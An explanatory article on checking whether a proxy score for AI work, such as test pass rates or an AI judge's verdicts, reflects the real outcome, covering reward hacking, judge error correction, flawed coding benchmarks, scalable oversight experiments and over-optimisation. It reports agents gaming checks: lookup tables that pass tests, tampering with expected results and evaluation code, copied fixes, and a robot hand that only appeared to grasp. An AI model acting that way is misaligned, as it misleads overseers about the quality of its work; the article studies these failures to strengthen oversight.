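# Overseeing AI systems by a score: how to check whether a good score means a good outcome

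## What the overseer sees and what it wants

People who train or use an AI system seldom observe directly whether its work had the effect they wanted. Instead, they reward, select or release systems based on a signal that is easier to observe, such as a user's rating, a test result or a second model's evaluation. This works as long as the signal and the effect rise and fall together. It is hard to know when they do, particularly once a system has been trained to raise the signal or can act on the signal directly.

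Suppose someone asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and revises programs with little human help, to build a database. Some hours later the agent delivers 20,000 lines of code and reports that all 60 tests pass. The person who asked for it cannot read that much code. These numbers are close to the averages in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a set of 30 programming tasks ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Its reference solutions average 19,500 lines, and the agent is given an average of 59 visible tests per task.

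Companies face the same problem at scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before they go in). By April 2026, output per developer had nearly doubled, and the load on each reviewer had doubled too. Automated review had come to cover more changes than human review, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Reverted changes and later fixes did not become more frequent, so the study gives no sign that the code got worse, although a count of reverts includes only the faults that somebody noticed. It is also unclear whether using AI to review code relieves the reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations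 to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company and found that those who used AI for review did not report less trouble keeping up with the volume.

### The terms, applied to the database

The *outcome* is the effect the overseer wants, whether or not anyone observes it, here a database that returns the right records when its owner needs them. The *score*, or proxy, is the observable signal that stands in for the outcome, here the share of tests that pass. The *overseer* is the person, team or system that decides from the available evidence whether the work is good. A *judge* is a human or model that gives a verdict on one piece of work, and it is often weaker than the system whose work it judges. If the owner asks a second model to read the code and recommend accepting or rejecting it, that model is a judge. The owner,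 as overseer, still has to decide how far to trust its recommendations. *Ground truth* means outcome labels that people trust enough to check the score against.

A *policy* is an AI system seen as a rule for choosing actions or outputs. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training or selection pushes a policy towards higher scores. The pressure is low when an agent writes the database once and then runs the tests, and much higher when it revises the database for a hundred rounds until every test passes.

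Overseers need to state the outcome they want carefully, because the same act can satisfy one overseer and not another. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) found that some agents in training, when told to fix a bug, searched for the published fix instead of working it out. Someone who only wants the bug gone may be content with a copied fix. The Qwen Team wanted a model that can debug, and passing a test with a copied fix doesn't show that the model can.

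### How a score shapes a system

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by making it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against those predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, used this method to train agents for Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes the same work, reports that a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. These took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The score in RLHF is an indirect measure of the outcome, because the reward model approximates people's choices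 and those choices approximate what is good. As *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, the training target is approval, so even if the reward model predicted people's choices perfectly, a policy could still exploit the difference between what people choose and what is good.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human judges with a model. The verdicts cost less, but they all share that model's blind spots. The Qwen Team says such judges capture more of what a user wants than tests do, but also finds that the policy can exploit them as it gets stronger.

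Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, uses no reward model. A program compares the answer with a key or checks a stated constraint, and the policy receives a fixed reward if the check succeeds and nothing if it fails. For the database, the check would be the test suite. Despite the name "verifiable", such a checker can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models every checker as having two error rates, one for accepting wrong answers and one for rejecting right ones, and corrects the training for both.

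In best-of-n selection, the system produces n candidate outputs and the overseer keeps the one with the highest score. For example, the system might write ten drafts of the database, and the overseer would run the tests on each and use the draft that passes the most. This involves no training, so the policy doesn't change. The optimization pressure comes from selecting by score, and it grows with n.

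### Four ways in which score and outcome separate

The database can pass every test and still not do what its owner needs. This can happen in four ways, which need different remedies.

The score may omit something that matters. In the database task that Zhao and colleagues describe, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping records one at a time, while the specification also requires queries that combine them. An agent can therefore pass the visible tests with features that work individually but fail together. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests across the 30 tasks, but 43 to 48 percentage points lower on hidden tests that combined the same features. Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference as *reward hacking*, which means raising the score in ways that do not serve the intended outcome or that damage it. That seems too broad,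 because weaker models showed larger differences in the experiments, and an honest but mediocre programmer would produce one too. The difference measures how far the score has separated from the outcome, but does not identify the cause.

Errors in a score do limited harm until somebody uses the score to select outputs. Suppose a test suite wrongly passes one faulty program in twenty. An overseer who receives a single faulty program accepts it 5% of the time. If an agent keeps writing faulty programs, each with the same independent chance of passing, at least one will pass within twenty attempts about 64% of the time, even though the tests are as accurate as before. Mathematical models of over-optimisation describe how such losses grow with selection pressure. An extreme example is a "compiler" from the SpecBench experiments that consisted of a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs. The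 effect can also occur without such a blatant trick. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical case of a reward model that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selection then produces longer answers that are no better.

The harm from selecting by score varies. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of searching for a good program, one of which repeatedly refines the best-scoring draft so far. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this method produced the largest gap between visible and hidden test results. With the open-source agent OpenCode, it did better on the hidden tests than a more elaborate tree search. The risk of keeping the best-scoring draft therefore depends on the agent and the tests, and an overseer cannot tell how large it is from the winning score.

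A third possibility is that the system changes the evidence. An agent with write access to the project can edit a test until it expects the wrong answer, or alter the program that runs the tests. The Qwen Team had an automated reviewer check the training runs of one of their models, and it flagged tampering with the tests' expected results in 3.7% of runs and with the evaluation machinery in 8.3%. The tampering does not seem to have helped. Those runs passed 47% and 41% of the time, respectively, against 60% overall, perhaps because an agent that is already failing is more likely to tamper. The reviewer can make mistakes, so the percentages are estimates, but they show that tampering occurred even in an environment whose designers had already worked to prevent it. The lookup table did return the expected outputs on the tested inputs, and fresh inputs would expose it, but once an agent has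 rewritten the tests, a pass may carry no information about the program. The theory of partial observation covers the general case, in which the judge sees only signals that the system helps produce.

The last of the four is that the judge cannot understand the work, which can happen even when the evidence is complete and untouched. The database's owner has all twenty thousand lines and could open any of them. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports an experiment at OpenAI in which people judged whether a model's solutions to school mathematics problems were right. As training rewarded the model for correctness alone, people became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The experimenters had to limit people to 45 seconds because the problems were so easy, so the finding applies more to judges who are short of time, as the database's owner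 is, than to judges who cannot understand the work.

The best-known classification, by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, divides the subject differently, into four types that *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In *regressional* failure, the proxy differs somewhat from the goal, and the difference matters once people select on the proxy; *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. *Extremal* failure occurs when the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. *Causal* failure occurs when the two are correlated but pushing on the proxy does not move the goal. *Adversarial* failure occurs when somebody games the proxy. The first three types all describe selection on an imperfect score, and the fourth includes tampering and deliberate exploits such as the lookup table. The scheme has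 no separate type for a judge who cannot follow the work, since it deals with metrics and goals and gives little coverage to who reads the metric.

### From monetary targets to scalable oversight

Both classifications develop a remark by the British economist Charles Goodhart, from a paper on British monetary management that he gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies the paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity people have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had begun to target whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog repost of a first-person account that reads as Goodhart's own, says that by 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken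 down, most severely for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. It calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated the law in its more familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to machine learning with the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its designer notices that successful cleaning goes along with using bleach and rewards the robot for using it, so the robot may pour bleach down the drain. They also named the problem of *scalable oversight*, which is how to ensure safe behaviour when the designer has little access to the true objective. The designer would like to reward the robot by how happy the user would be after a few hours of close inspection,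 but that would take too long for every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. As one framework for the problem, Amodei and colleagues proposed a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its true reward for only a few episodes, or a few steps within them, but is still judged on its performance in all episodes.

In that formulation, the overseer can get a true verdict, but it is expensive. The emphasis has since moved from cost to the overseer's ability. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The term is now usually used broadly, for methods of supervising AI work that the overseer cannot reliably or affordably evaluate unaided. If reading the code is only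 expensive, the owner of the database can pay an engineer to read a random tenth of it, but paying for more reading will not help if no available engineer could judge the code.

In an early experiment with human feedback, both the evidence and the judge were at fault. OpenAI described in 2017 a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object and that learned from the feedback of people who watched it on video. The policy placed the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the evaluators could not judge depth well enough to notice. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

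An overseer who has only a favourable score can check it in a fixed order. She begins with programs whose behaviour in use is already known and checks whether the score separated the good ones from the bad. A score that fails this check is of no use under harder conditions. Next she estimates how optimisation will affect the score, because agreement between score and outcome on ordinary programs may not extend to the program that scores best after a hundred rounds of revision. She then lists everything the agent could have influenced, including the tests, the program that runs them and the report of their results. Where direct evidence of the outcome is available, from hidden tests, an expert's reading or some months of use, she gathers as much as the stakes justify. For work whose outcome nobody can observe in time, she has to strengthen the judge, for instance by splitting the judgement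 into smaller ones or by having other models criticise the work and argue over it.

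## Comparing the score with known outcomes

An overseer can measure a score's errors only on work whose true outcome is known. Suppose the agent that wrote the database then writes 10,000 smaller programs for a company, and 92% of them pass their tests. The overseer picks 200 of the 10,000 at random and pays an engineer to check whether each one does what its user needed. She hides the test results from the engineer, since someone who knows that a program passed may look less carefully for faults. The sample also has to include both passes and failures. A sample of programs that users complained about would make the tests look worse than they are, and a sample of failed programs would contain none of the bad ones that passed.

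Suppose 184 of the 200 programs passed the tests, again 92%. The engineer finds that 34 of those 184 are bad, as are all 16 that failed. A *confusion table* shows the four combinations of test result (pass or fail) and actual quality (good or bad).

| | Good program | Bad program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 150 | 34 | 184 |
| Fails the tests | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

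The test results match the engineer's judgment on 166 of the 200 programs, an overall accuracy of 83%. That is only 8 percentage points better than approving every program, which would be right 75% of the time. *Sensitivity*, the share of good programs that the tests pass, is 150 out of 150, or 100%. *Specificity*, the share of bad programs that the tests reject, is only 16 out of 50, or 32%. The tests therefore pass about two in three bad programs, which can't be worked out from the overall accuracy alone.

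The Matthews correlation coefficient condenses the table into one number that a rubber stamp cannot inflate. The biochemist Brian Matthews used it in 1975 to grade predictions of protein structure. Write TP for good programs that pass, TN for bad programs that fail, FP for bad programs that pass and FN for good programs that fail. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

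A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. For the table above, the coefficient is (150 × 16 − 34 × 0) / √(184 × 150 × 50 × 16), or about 0.51. It is most useful when bad work is rare. In a batch of 200 programs with 10 bad ones, the rubber stamp is 95% accurate, but its coefficient is 0 by convention. A judge that catches 8 of the 10 but also rejects 12 good programs is 93% accurate and has a coefficient of 0.54, and most overseers would prefer it.

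The Matthews coefficient does not show which kind of mistake the tests made, because exchanging FP and FN in the formula does not change the result. If the 34 mistakes had all been good programs that the tests rejected, the coefficient would still have been 0.51, but the company would have lost some useful work instead of installing faulty programs. For yes-or-no verdicts, the ordinary correlation equals the Matthews coefficient, so it has the same defect. With graded scores, the correlation also misses constant errors, so a judge that gives every program two points too many has the same correlation with the outcome as one that gives the right number. The overseer therefore needs the whole table, and for graded scores the average error too.

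The choice of measure can change which judge looks better. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several language models whether the source article supported each of 7,793 summaries, and compared their answers with human labels. Their accuracies ran from 70% to 74% and their correlations from 0.42 to 0.50, but one model with 72.1% accuracy had a lower correlation than another with 70.1%. An older model trained on labels of this kind reached a correlation of 0.59. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agree with one another on only 73%. A second AI judge that confirms the first may share its errors. Disagreement among the human raters also makes their labels a less reliable ground truth and limits how closely any judge can match them.

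### Correcting the pass rate

The overseer can also use the 200 labels to correct the 92%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. The overseer averages the score over all the outputs, then subtracts the average amount by which the score exceeds the outcome in the labelled sample. Here the average score is 0.92. In the sample, 34 programs have a score of 1 and an outcome of 0, and none has the reverse, so the average excess is 34/200 = 0.17. The corrected estimate is 0.92 − 0.17 = 0.75.

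The 95% interval around it is ±1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N), where V₁ is the variance of the score's error, V₂ is the variance of the score itself, n is the number of labels and N is the number of outputs. Here V₁ is 0.17 × 0.83, or 0.141, and n is 200. V₂ is 0.92 × 0.08, or 0.074, and N is 10,000, so V₂/N adds almost nothing and the interval is ±0.05. Using the labels alone, the overseer would also have estimated 0.75, with an interval of ±0.06. Most of what she learns therefore comes from the engineer's labels. The 10,000 test results narrow the interval about as much as 63 more labels would.

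*PPI++* (2023) points out that when the score predicts outcomes poorly, the plain method may give a wider interval than the labels alone. It therefore multiplies the score by a weight in both steps, and a useless score receives a weight near zero. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the score is biased. With the best weight, using the score reduces the sampling variance by a share roughly equal to the square of the score's correlation with the outcome. For the test suite this is 0.51², or 26%, and the best weight (about 0.8) hardly improves on the plain method. With a correlation of 0.9, the reduction would be 81%, and 200 labels would give the same precision as about a thousand labels without the score.

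*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting an AI judge's pass rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for medical screening tests. The formula divides (pass rate + specificity − 1) by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For the programs this gives 0.24/0.32, which is again 0.75. Unlike subtracting a fixed 0.17, the Rogan–Gladen estimate remains valid when the share of good work differs between the labelled sample and the outputs under test, as long as the judge treats good work and bad work as it did in the sample.

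This robustness makes the estimate less precise when the judge is weak, because dividing by 0.32 roughly triples every sampling error in the numerator. With the same 200 labels, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives an interval of about ±0.10, wider than the engineer's labels alone would give. They also worked out when their method beats using the labels alone. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs and can score unlimited outputs, it has to be right at least 85% of the time to help at all. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps only when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven AI judges they examined was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. An overseer who can get labels should therefore use the table to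 check whether adding the judge's verdicts improves the estimate.

### When the policy changes

The figure of 0.17 describes the test suite's errors on programs that one policy wrote. Suppose the company trains the agent further on its test results, and the pass rate rises to 95%. Subtracting the old 0.17 gives an estimate of 78% good programs, and the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old error rates gives 84%. Both estimates are higher than before the extra training. But if the agent has learned to write bad programs that pass these particular tests, so that specificity has fallen from 32% to 10%, only 50% of its programs are good, a drop of a third. The company could detect this drop only by labeling programs from the new policy.

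Error rates differ between policies even when nobody has trained against the judge. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. He measured the judge's performance with Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0 for a judge no better than chance. J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's, with an interval that included zero, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. J differed less between the models on mathematics questions. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, this shared correction distorted the comparison more than using the raw verdicts did. Fiedler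 advises estimating J separately for each model before sharing any correction, but this requires many of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

The same difficulty can arise within one policy's work if the judge errs more on some kinds of output than on others. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts an AI judge's confidence separately for each group, but warns that the method may not protect groups missing from the labelled data. The method also inherits the limits of the human preferences used as labels. If a sample of the 10,000 programs included no payment software, it would give no assurance about payment software.

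Medicine has a general condition for when a proxy can stand in for an outcome. Trials often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure or tumour size, because waiting for deaths takes years. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test for the treatment's effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for its effect on the outcome. He derived the central condition that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that among patients with the same surrogate value, knowing who received the treatment does not help predict the outcome. In symbols, P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

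For an AI system, the policy takes the place of the treatment, so Prentice's criterion requires that a passing program be equally likely to be good whichever policy produced it. In the example above, 82% of the original agent's passing programs were good (150 of 184), but only about 53% of the retrained agent's were. The tests therefore fail the criterion, even though they correlated with quality before the retraining.

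The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning that a score can improve while the outcome gets worse. People who have had a heart attack and have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. In the late 1980s, CAST tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. The investigators randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The association between extra beats and death was real, but the drugs also affected survival in another way, probably by provoking fatal rhythm disturbances. Even a very large study of untreated patients could not have measured that effect.

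Prentice's criterion is hard to use as grounds for replacing true outcomes with a surrogate. To verify it, investigators need true outcomes under both treatments, so the surrogate can't replace those outcomes in that trial. It can only do so for the next treatment, where they have to assume that the relationship still holds. An overseer makes the same assumption whenever she applies an old confusion table to a new model. Training the model on the score makes this assumption especially doubtful, and more labels may not fully restore the judge's agreement with experts. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write stories for an AI judge, then revised the judge's instructions with fresh expert grades. The judge's agreement with the expert generally stayed below its starting level.

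### SWE-bench: when the tests themselves are wrong

Comparing scores with outcomes can also show that a score was faulty from the start. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model tries to fix real problems reported in open-source software, and each fix is graded by running the tests that accompanied the original human repair. Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI paid software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each, and in 2024 published 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified. Developers used it as a standard measure of coding ability for a year and a half.

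A second review found that many problems were still defective. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need to have. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't specify. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a fix for three faults.

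The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. A model that solved every sound problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the preceding six months, so the apparent slowdown may be partly because scores were nearing this ceiling.

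Models could also score above the ceiling without being better programmers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter whose name the task didn't give, and the model recalled the name from the project's release notes. OpenAI probed models from three developers, and all of them could reproduce details of some problems or their published fixes, which suggests that they had seen them in training. The benchmark therefore rejected some correct work and credited some models with skill for what they had remembered. These errors may partly cancel out in the average, so a plausible total score would not have revealed them.

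OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. The leading pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and human-supervised AI agents and a separate group of engineers then reviewed them. The agents' review classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers classed 249 as broken (34.1%). An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

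If the engineers are right, only about 66% of the tasks are sound, so a model with an 80% pass rate must have passed many broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. The engineers found this to be the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' 4.1%. A model can also pass by guessing an unstated requirement or finding the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

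The first OpenAI audit began with failures and the second with tasks that a filter had flagged, so neither was the random check described at the start of this section. Their approach finds unfair rejections efficiently but can miss undeserved passes. An overseer who adopts a benchmark should also have someone read a random sample of passing solutions, and should keep separate counts of good work rejected and bad work accepted. Tests that the system has never seen are another check, though they can contain the same faults.

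### Testing a method of oversight

An overseer may also want to know whether a whole procedure works, for example whether people who question an AI system about its answer judge it more accurately than people who only read the answer. The procedure is meant for work that the overseer cannot judge, where nobody can count the procedure's errors. Researchers therefore test it first on questions that are too hard for the overseers but that someone else can answer.

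Ajeya Cotra proposed such a design in 2021 under the name *sandwiching*. The researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than the non-expert participants but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, and continue until they are satisfied. The experts grade the result only after that. If it falls short, the researchers revise the method and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because in real use no expert will be available to correct the result.

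Anthropic tried a simplified version in 2022, with existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that was often wrong. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was too little time to read the story.

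| Correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either alone, even though they had no special technique for questioning it. They were less good at judging when they were right. On the 84 MMLU questions where the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, the answer was correct 81% of the time. For oversight, this gap matters as much as average accuracy, because outside an experiment people decide whether to accept an answer based on how confident they are in it.

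The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and five participants per task. Anthropic excluded one participant from each group who had done better unaided than the model, because sandwiching requires the model to outperform the unaided participant. This also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. An overseer whose question has no known answer gets no such feedback. Anthropic did not consider the method adequate for more capable systems.

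Counting the judge's correct verdicts can also give a high score to a judge who exercises no oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a procedure in which the judge believes whatever the AI system claims. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who trusted it blindly would be over 90% accurate. That accuracy would come entirely from the model's honesty, and the same judge would believe a dishonest model too.

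Their alternative, the *agent score difference*, measures how much better a system does by arguing for the truth. The experimenters run the procedure twice on each question, instructing the system to defend the correct answer in one run and a wrong answer in the other. If p is the probability that the judge ends up giving to the answer being defended, then

agent score difference = log p(true answer defended) − log p(false answer defended)

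If a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 in one run and the false answer 0.6 in the other, the difference is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. The blindly trusting judge gives a probability of 1 in both runs, so the difference is zero.

In a trial on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version of the measure that avoids infinite values and equals twice the gap between the two probabilities. The difference was 1.24 when the judge answered unaided, and 1.37 to 1.42 with debate, in which two systems defend opposite answers. It fell to between 0.28 and 0.37 when a single system defended one answer and the judge could question it, which means that the conversation made this judge easier to mislead. Because the trial used one judge and easy problems, these figures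 are weak evidence of how the procedures would rank elsewhere, but they show a harm that a count of correct verdicts could miss if the system were usually honest.

The measure depends on how well current models can imitate a dishonest system when told to. A system that had learned to deceive in training might use arguments that an instructed model does not produce. The reported figures are also averages, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too, since a single piece of harmful code that slips through may do more damage than many small errors. They also check whether the difference grows as the arguing model becomes more persuasive, to judge how a procedure will hold up against stronger systems. The difference grew in all four versions of debate, but they had only a handful of models from which to estimate the trend.

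Both tests also need questions with known answers, and these are unusual in ways that may make a method look better than it is. They tend to be short and have one right answer, and similar questions are common on the web, so a model may have trained on some like them. Anthropic raised this concern about its own multiple-choice questions. Researchers can test how well a method carries over to a new subject by developing it on one subject and grading it once on another, with the answers withheld until the end. They cannot run this test on questions that nobody can answer, so there an overseer has to rely on an argument for why the method should still work.

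## What happens to a score when a system is optimised for it

The engineer's 200 programs were a random sample, so her labels show how the test suite errs on typical programs. They may not show how it errs when an agent writes a hundred drafts and delivers the one with the highest score. Choosing the highest score favours drafts that are unusually good, but it also favours drafts whose scores are much too high.

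### The best of a hundred drafts

In the simplest model, each draft's score is its outcome plus an error. The outcome and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Across all drafts, this score is right on average and has a correlation of 0.71 with the outcome, higher than the test suite's 0.51. If the overseer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 drafts, that draft's expected score is about 3.5, but its expected outcome is only about 1.8.

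The highest of 100 standard normal values averages 2.51. The score is the sum of two such values and has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Outcome and error vary equally, so each supplies half of any given score on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derive the general rule in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With both means at zero and V for variance, it is

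expected outcome = score × V(outcome) / [V(outcome) + V(error)]

The highest-scoring of 10 drafts has an expected score of 2.2 and an expected outcome of 1.1. With 10,000 drafts, these rise to 5.4 and 2.7. As the number of drafts grows, the score overstates the chosen draft's quality by more, but the outcome keeps improving. On average, an overseer who believes the winning score will get a worse outcome than she expects, but a better one than if she had picked a draft at random.

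### Rare but enormous errors

This result depends on how often very large errors occur. Under a normal distribution, they are so rare that a score of 10 most likely comes from an outcome near 5 and an error near 5. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1/x², for any x above 1. The chance of an error above 10 is then 1 in 100, while the chance of an outcome above 5 is still about 1 in 3.5 million. Almost every draft that scores above 10 is therefore an ordinary draft with a huge error. The expected outcome is about 0.2 for drafts that score above 10 and about 0.02 for drafts that score above 100.

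*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that raising the required score can eventually erase the whole gain from selection. The proof covers a broad class of *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. It assumes that the error is independent of the outcome and has a sufficiently heavier tail. A bounded score, such as a test pass rate, rules out errors of this kind, but a lookup table can still score 100%, the same as a program that solves the task.

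The usual safeguard in RLHF is a penalty on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)], summed over all outputs y

The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed, and grows as the policy more often produces outputs that were rare under the starting policy. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.19 for the better of two drafts and 3.6 for the best of a hundred.

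This penalty fails when errors are heavy-tailed. In the example above, one in a trillion of the starting policy's outputs has an error above a million. If training changes only the frequency of such outputs, raising it to one in 10,000, the average score rises by about 200 while the average outcome stays the same, and the divergence is less than 0.002. Larger errors would give a higher score for a smaller divergence.

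Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for chat, and neither seemed to have this problem. They scored 30,000 random strings with the smaller model and 16,000 chatbot answers with the larger one, and both sets of scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards, but a policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a divergence of about 13. They tested only these two models, and they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails, which are common in real-world data. Their proof that light-tailed errors are harmless also assumes that the error is independent of the outcome, which they think is probably false in practice.

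### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before the outcome gets worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the outcome. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and then scored the policies' answers with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising.

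They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and set that policy's gold score to zero. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n selection: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

Here a describes the initial gain, and b describes how quickly the gain wears off. The square root has a theoretical basis. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 1, no policy can improve the average by more than √2 × d. For the best of a hundred drafts this limit is 2.69, and an overseer who could see the outcomes and pick the best draft would gain 2.51 on average.

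If a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = a/(2b) = 2.5 and returns to zero when d = a/b = 5. The formula for the divergence gives the number of drafts needed to reach each point.

| Drafts | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

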